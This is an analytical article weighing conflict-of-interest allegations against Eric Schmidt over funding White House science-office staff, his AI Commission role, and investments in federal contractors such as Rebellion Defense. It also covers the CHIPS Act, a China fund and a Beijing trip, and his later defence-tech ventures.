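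In *Statement on Science Funding*, its reply to the first article, Schmidt Futures (2022) called itself "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that contributed to the fellowship fund. Equal contributions would have been 5 per cent each. In December, Schmidt Futures and the Federation both gave a much higher figure, saying that no funder provided more than 30 per cent of the project's money, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group.

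Schmidt's share was at most 30 per cent and may have been lower. If he gave the full 30 per cent and the Federation spread it evenly, he paid the equivalent of about seven of the 24 salaries. "Helped fund" is therefore a fair description. The Tech Transparency Project's claim that he was using the programme to "install his allies" goes further than its evidence, which ties only a handful of the fellows to his organisations.

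The group also argued that Schmidt Futures had understated its part in the project. An article in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology* credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project, and the Federation's 2021 annual report listed it first among the organisation's funders. These facts are compatible with the 30 per cent figure, since a founder can supply less than a third of a project's budget, but they make "just one of 20" sound too modest. Outsiders could not easily check Schmidt Futures' share because the company behind it did not have to name its grantees to the tax authorities.

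### From salaries to profits

Critics argued that Schmidt's money paid officials and gave him influence over them. They said this influence could change policy, and that those changes could raise the value of his investments, several of which were in AI.

Both the payments and officials' awareness of their source are well documented. Thompson reported that people in the White House sometimes treated the Federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable sources of funding for jobs. A conference programme listed John Whitmer, a fellow at the Department of Education, as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". People who know that a billionaire is paying them, or might pay for their next colleague, have a reason to take his calls, though no one produced a case in which he asked such a person for something.

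There is no evidence that the money changed a decision. Schmidt Futures said that its staff had made no policy decisions through the science office, and that Thompson's first article contained "no evidence or examples to the contrary". The Tech Transparency Project pointed to similar proposals from the Day One Project and Schmidt Futures, which both wanted the Commerce Department to take charge of policy on the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology). But the overlap is not surprising, because employees and fellows of Schmidt Futures had written several of the Day One Project's papers. Both organisations also published their proposals, and the similarity does not show that a fellow inside an agency acted on them.

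The evidence for financial gain is weaker still. The Federation reported placing a fellow at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services to work on immigration and AI. The Tech Transparency Project suggested that this could help Rebellion Defense, which "appears to have contracts" with that agency. It based the claim about contracts on an interview in which a Rebellion engineer recalled meeting some of the company's founders while working with the agency, which doesn't show that Rebellion ever sold anything to it. The group also pointed to six fellows at the Department of Energy and to Schmidt's stakes in clean-energy companies, one of which supplies solar power in Africa, but it didn't identify any decision that had benefited those companies.

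Wallace was worried about a donor with AI investments acquiring access to an office that shapes AI policy. The payments and the officials' knowledge of them are enough to raise that concern, even without proof of profit. Ethics rules restrict outside payments partly because influence is so hard to trace afterwards.

A spokesperson for Schmidt told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements", The Washington Times (2022) reported. This may well be true, but the law requires little disclosure from someone who only gives money. A Schmidt Futures spokesperson quoted by InfluenceWatch called the funding legal and well intended, and did not believe the organisation had "any more undue influence than anyone else" in the project.

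### An office that lives on borrowed staff

Schmidt Futures' main defence was that the science office had been "chronically underfunded" and had used pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years. The 1976 law that created the office urges its director to draw on the services and personnel of private organisations. Schmidt Futures said the office kept full control of its appointments and policies. The White House said that its ties to Schmidt were not unusual and that officials had handled any ethical issues properly.

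Staffing figures support the claim about dependence. OGE counted 27 full-time employees in its 2022 report, while AIP put the whole staff at roughly 140. Most of the others must have been part-time, unpaid or on someone else's payroll. This way of staffing the office was not created for Schmidt's benefit. OGE's *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) still listed only 21 full-time employees, although 128 people had to file confidential financial disclosures.

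The office needed donors because it was underfunded, but that does not show that a large investor in AI was a suitable one. An office with so many people from outside also needs reliable ethics checks, and its checks had gaps. The 2022 inspection covered January 2021 to August 2022 and did not mention Schmidt. Five of the 18 confidential disclosure reports due from newcomers were late, and three of the office's seven special government employees had received no ethics training in 2021. The office then required newcomers to file within two weeks instead of the usual 30 days. Even so, the 2025 inspection found that two people who had joined in 2024 had conflicts of interest that the office should have addressed.

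### The records suit and Senator Grassley's letter

On 7 April 2022, Protect the Public's Trust asked the office for its correspondence with Schmidt Futures, Rebellion Defense, the Federation and other organisations. In June the office estimated that it would finish within four weeks. The group had received nothing when it sued under FOIA on 2 December.

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the office's new director, Arati Prabhakar, on 10 January 2023. Relying largely on Thompson's two articles, he said that Schmidt's technology investments made his part in funding salaries a conflict-of-interest concern. He did not claim that anyone had broken the law. He based his argument on the personnel agency's guidance that assignments under the Act should serve "a sound public purpose", which he wrote did not include serving companies or their shareholders. He also questioned why the Department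 of Energy had been finding money for a White House post.

He asked for a list of everyone working at the office under the Act, the names of those the Federation paid, and all records mentioning Schmidt or his organisations, with a deadline of 24 January. He also requested the written agreement behind each assignment. These agreements could be a better test of the critics' case than the salary figures, because they should include what each fellow was there to work on and what the office had decided about conflicts of interest.

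## Reports on AI investments and federal contracts, from October 2022

In the autumn of 2022, reporters examined Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, from which he could profit personally. On 31 October, the technology news site Protocol published Kate Kaye's article "Inside Eric Schmidt's push to profit from an AI cold war with China". Schmidt had urged the government to spend more on AI, and Kaye reported that his firm had meanwhile "invested in companies that have received multimillion-dollar contracts from federal agencies". Some of the investments and contract awards dated from his time as chairman of the two advisory bodies. Senator Warren's office relied on Kaye's article and a CNBC report from a week earlier in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December.

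### Rebellion, Duality and Beacon

Rebellion Defense is the best-documented case. HigherGov's *Rebellion Defense*, a profile in a database of federal contractors, puts the company's founding in April 2019 and its registration as a federal vendor on 6 June. According to Guyer, Innovation Endeavors invested the following month, when Schmidt chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the AI Commission. He still chaired the commission in November 2020, when the Air Force picked Rebellion as one of the companies that could work on its Advanced Battle Management System, which uses cloud computing and AI to get information to forces on the battlefield.

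Innovation Endeavors also invested in Duality Technologies, which makes software for analysing data while it stays encrypted. According to Warren, citing Kaye, Duality won contracts with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, while Schmidt was chairman of the AI Commission. Warren gave neither the value of the contracts nor the date of the investment. The date matters because investing in a contractor after becoming a government adviser is different from already holding the investment.

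Beacon, a logistics company, fits the allegation less well. Warren did not say that it had a federal contract, and its connection to Schmidt's government work was its use of AI, which many companies used by then. Citing CNBC, she wrote that Schmidt had invested in Beacon personally and that it used AI in products for shippers who manage freight. Because he had not invested through a fund, any profit would go directly to him. He had disclosed the stake to the government, but nobody had publicly connected it with his advisory work until 2022.

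Warren also cited Kaye's figure of more than $2 billion that Schmidt "and his business partners" had invested in AI companies. The figure doesn't show Schmidt's own share, or how much of the money went to companies that sold anything to the government.

### The $950 million ceiling

Kaye's article, as Warren quoted it, described Rebellion as selected "to receive up to $950 million in contracts" from the Air Force. This was technically possible, but it makes the award sound much larger than it was. The contract notice, reproduced in AFCEA's *Air Force Selects Firms for $950 Million JADC2 Capability Effort*, names 24 companies, including Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, that had "collectively" received contracts with a $950 million ceiling. These were indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency first approves a group of suppliers and later places orders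 with them. Rebellion won the right to compete for those orders until May 2025.

The pool also included more than 24 companies. Defense Daily's *Air Force Awards JADC2 Contracts with $950 Million Ceiling* dates the award to 4 November and notes that 28 other companies had received similar contracts in May. Inside Defense put the total after the November round at about 95 vendors. If the Air Force had spent the full $950 million and divided it evenly, each company would have received just under $40 million among 24, or about $10 million among 95. The Air Force did not have to spend the full amount or divide it evenly.

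Some companies in the pool may have earned nothing. In a later round, the Air Force committed no money when it made the awards, according to the notice in AFCEA's *Air Force Selects Companies in $950 Million JADC2 Software Capability Effort*. Rebellion's round came with some initial orders, but the notice did not list their value or recipients. A place in the pool was still useful to a start-up less than two years old, both for the chance of orders and as something to show investors.

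Other members of the AI Commission besides Schmidt had an interest in the programme. Eric Horvitz worked for Microsoft, which joined the pool in the same round as Rebellion, and Safra Catz ran Oracle, which joined later. Schmidt's defenders can argue that this shows the pool was open to almost any serious supplier. His critics can reply that several of the people advising the government to buy more AI worked for companies seeking to sell it.

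### Warren's letter to the Pentagon

Warren began with the commission's final report of 1 March 2021, which called for doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The report added that, if anything, it "underplays the investments America will need to make". She then linked the report to the Senate version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2023, which set aside an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. In early 2021, while he still led the commission, Schmidt had testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafted the bill.

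The best evidence of Schmidt's influence in Warren's letter is his own boast, which she cites from CNBC, that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion" and that a similar team working on "the secret stuff" had had a comparable impact. If he was right, the $75 million was a trivial part of what the commission achieved, and most of the $200 billion presumably had nothing to do with companies he owned.

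Warren wrote in her letter that the recommendations "could direct funds" to Schmidt and his partners. Her office's press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), went further, stating that he "stands to benefit" from the increase. The letter's wording fits her evidence better, because she did not trace any of the new money to a company in his portfolio.

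She asked Austin ten questions and requested answers by 17 January 2023. She asked whether the Pentagon had given Schmidt or other members waivers from the ethics rules, and whether it had asked anyone to sell an investment or stay out of a meeting. She also asked whether the Pentagon knew about Beacon while Schmidt chaired the AI Commission and, if so, whether anyone advised him to recuse himself or sell. Another question was whether the Pentagon had referred any concerns about its advisory boards to ethics officials or the inspector general.

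Warren asked whether the Pentagon had received any disclosure of Innovation Endeavors' investments in current or prospective contractors. Recusals depend on members' disclosure reports. If a report named the venture fund but not the companies it had invested in, the ethics staff might not have known that Schmidt had an interest in Rebellion or Duality.

Austin may not have been able to answer all of this. Congress had set up the AI Commission as a separate body in the executive branch, so the Pentagon may not have had records of the commission members' waivers and recusals, if there were any.

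Austin had suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards in January 2021 to review whether each was needed. Warren had praised the decision and urged the department to check that members were complying with the ethics rules. In December 2022 she asked whether the review had changed anything. She also promoted her Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, which would make agencies publish advisory committee members' ethics and recusal information and put special government employees under the same ethics laws as other federal staff. Publishing this information would have let outsiders see whether Schmidt had recused himself from anything. Applying the same ethics laws would have made less difference to the main complaint, because the criminal conflict-of-interest law already covered him, and its limit to particular matters applies to full-time officials too.

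### Contracts, spending and the criminal statute

The Air Force's award to Rebellion was plainly a particular matter, and Schmidt's seat on the company's board was enough to give him an interest in it, but Warren did not show that he participated in it. An Air Force contracting office in Ohio made the award after "fair and open competition", according to the notice, and neither the Defense Innovation Board nor the AI Commission chose suppliers. A recommendation from Schmidt would have counted as participation, but Warren did not cite one. Duality's contracts raise the same problem, and it is also unclear whether he knew about them.

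The size of the award affects how much he stood to gain, but not whether he broke the law.

Schmidt certainly took part in the $32 billion recommendation, but it was broad policy, which makes it weak evidence of a crime. The $75 million is weaker still, since senators proposed it in July 2022, about nine months after the commission closed.

Advice about the battle management programme would be harder to classify. A pool of 95 vendors looks more like an industry than like the two or three likely winners in the ethics regulations' example. But an ethics official might regard suppliers of military command software as a distinct class, which would make the programme a particular matter.

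The critics established that Schmidt took part in the policy and that his companies won the contracts, but nobody has shown that he took part in a contract, so they have not shown a violation of the statute. Objecting to the combination of his policy role and his investments is still reasonable, because he could gain from the policy without mentioning a company.

### The case for Schmidt

Schmidt's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project in 2023 that Schmidt had "volunteered his time" under administrations of both parties, and repeated that he had met all disclosure requirements. His work for the Defense Innovation Board was unpaid. Even Warren accepted that he had reported his stake in Beacon, which supports the claim about disclosure.

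There are also arguments in Schmidt's favor that his spokesperson did not make. The government wanted advice on AI from people who had built it, and in 2018 nearly all of them had money in the industry. Congress knew this when its members appointed executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google alongside him. *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine* (Knight, 2023), a Wired profile, suggested that he might be uniquely well placed to help the government reinvent its technology. Excluding everyone with a stake would have left the commission to academics and retired officials, many of whom consult for the same companies.

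Schmidt was also not alone in his advice. Fourteen other commissioners worked on the final report, and Congress could reject any of it. He kept giving the same advice at his own expense after the commission closed, which suggests that he believed it. His investment in Rebellion, which raised $63 million in 2019, can only have been a small part of the fortune he made at Google. After years of investigation by reporters, two watchdog groups and a senator, nobody has produced a message in which he asked an official to favour one of his companies.

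The argument from expertise justifies the interests Schmidt already had when he was appointed, such as his Alphabet shares, but it does not explain why his firm needed to invest in Rebellion, a new military AI company, eight months after he joined the AI Commission. The government needed what he had learned at Google, which he could have shared without that investment. The law allowed the investment, but he could have avoided most of the later criticism by waiting until he left the commission.

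### The 2023 witness form and the Atlantic article

Schmidt publicly disclosed more of his financial interests when he testified to a House committee on competition with China in May 2023, because its rules required him to complete a form that the committee would publish. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, he said that he was a director, officer or adviser of companies "including but not limited to" Rebellion Defense; Civis Analytics, a data firm; SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that began inside Alphabet; and Hillspire, his family office. He added that he had "numerous investments", some as a passive partner in funds that other people managed.

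The form's two pages of answers gave no amounts and did not name Innovation Endeavors. Schmidt answered "none" to a question about federal contracts. That was consistent with Rebellion's awards because the question covered only him and the charity he was representing. Even so, Schmidt had to tell the public more about his directorships as a witness at one hearing than it had learned from the AI Commission's disclosures in the three years he led it.

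In December 2022, Schmidt and Robert Work, the commission's former vice chair, published an article in the Atlantic proposing a military strategy that relied heavily on AI. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) pointed out that the magazine did not tell readers about Schmidt's venture firm or the military AI company that Work chaired. The magazine should have disclosed both ties in a sentence under the article.

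### The CHIPS Act

In July 2023 the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* extended the allegation to semiconductors. The CHIPS Act, passed in 2022, provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. It grew partly out of a $100 billion research plan. Senator Charles Schumer said in 2019 that he had "received input" on that plan from Schmidt. In July 2021, while still chairman of the AI Commission, Schmidt said it had "played a big role" in getting an earlier version of the act through the Senate.

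The group found that several organizations linked to Schmidt had invested in chip companies. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron and NXP, among others. Tomorrow Ventures, another investment firm he had founded, owned nearly a million shares in Navitas, and a company he chaired had joined a $4 million investment in a chip start-up. People close to Schmidt had also set up America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that hoped to attract government money. The fund replied that it had not applied for or received any money under the Act and had not lobbied for its passage, although it had paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022.

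This case is legally more awkward for Schmidt than the $32 billion for AI research. Chip manufacturers are a fairly distinct class, and in his House form he listed himself as a director of the family foundation, whose interests would count as his under the statute. But the group did not establish what the foundation owned in 2021, or what Schmidt did about the bill as an official rather than as a private advocate. It also did not show that any of these companies had received a subsidy. The Commerce Department had not yet announced the recipients in July 2023.

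### The China fund and the Beijing trip

In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024, the Tech Transparency Project reported that a Schmidt foundation had put nearly $17 million in 2019 into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that passes investors' money to a larger one run by the Chinese firm Hillhouse Capital. The group listed the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu among the larger fund's holdings. Schmidt was warning at the time that China used AI for authoritarian ends.

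A Hillhouse spokesperson disputed the finding, telling Quartz that there were "no Chinese AI companies in this portfolio at all", and later that the fund had never held any "pure AI companies". The second statement is narrower, and would be true even if the fund had owned Alibaba, which develops AI but earns most of its money from other businesses. When Bloomberg reported in 2023 that another Schmidt foundation held Alibaba and Tencent shares, Schmidt's spokesperson said a third-party manager had chosen them.

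The investment also fits badly with the theory that Schmidt gave advice for profit, and the charge is closer to hypocrisy than to self-dealing. The money belonged to a charity, and he was urging the United States to outcompete the companies in which the charity had supposedly invested.

The second finding is more serious because it concerns the use of government staff. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures emailed a research director at the AI Commission about people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The research director replied the same day that they would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on "interesting companies in Beijing". Schmidt went in November and met several people, including Kai-Fu Lee and Neil Shen, who both ran firms that invested in Chinese AI.

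Federal advisers may not ask subordinates to spend official time on private business. Unlike the conflict-of-interest crime, a breach of this rule requires neither a particular matter nor a financial interest, so the emails come closer to showing a breach than anything about the contracts does. They still do not prove one, because the request came from an employee and the released copies hide the names of the people who received the tasks, who may have been Schmidt's own staff. The trip also overlapped with the commission's subject, so its chairman could have had official reasons to meet Chinese AI investors, although his own employee had called the meetings personal. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment.

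Schmidt Futures was Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but the Tech Transparency Project and Quartz both called it a venture fund, which makes the request look more commercial than it was.

### Schmidt and Rebellion since 2022

Schmidt has since moved from financing military AI companies to building weapons technology himself. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that his company White Stork was developing autonomous drones. The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family* later reported that a start-up he backed was among the winners of a Pentagon drone competition.

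Schmidt also kept advising the government about AI. After the AI Commission closed, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a charity that hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. Goldman (2025) described him in Fortune as the central figure at the charity's Washington exhibition, where technology executives mixed with Army officers. According to Defense Daily's *Eric Schmdit-Backed Foundation Advises New Tech Innovation Budget for DoD*, the charity has urged the Trump administration to give the Pentagon a separate budget for AI, software and automation. The advice resembles the commission's, and his commercial interest in it is now more direct. But the conflict-of-interest crime covers only what people do in a federal post, so it does not apply to advice from a private charity.

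Rebellion did not become the giant that seemed likely given its founders' connections. Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington's most connected military tech startup* (2022) concluded that it was "falling short". Patja, McBrien and Guyer (2022) discussed the investigation in *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare. The podcast's introduction summed up the investigation by comparing the company to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing firm.

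Rebellion Defense survived and received more military work. Intelligence Community News listed an Army award in September 2023 and a Navy contract in February 2024, and in April 2025 the company announced that the Navy had expanded a contract for its target-recognition software. RankmyAI's *Rebellion Defense* (2026), a business listing, reports that it has 51 to 200 employees and describes its product as software that combines radar and other sensors. These awards all came well over a year after the AI Commission closed. Schmidt's influence as chairman does not appear to have made Rebellion rich, but a conflict of interest does not depend on the investment paying off.
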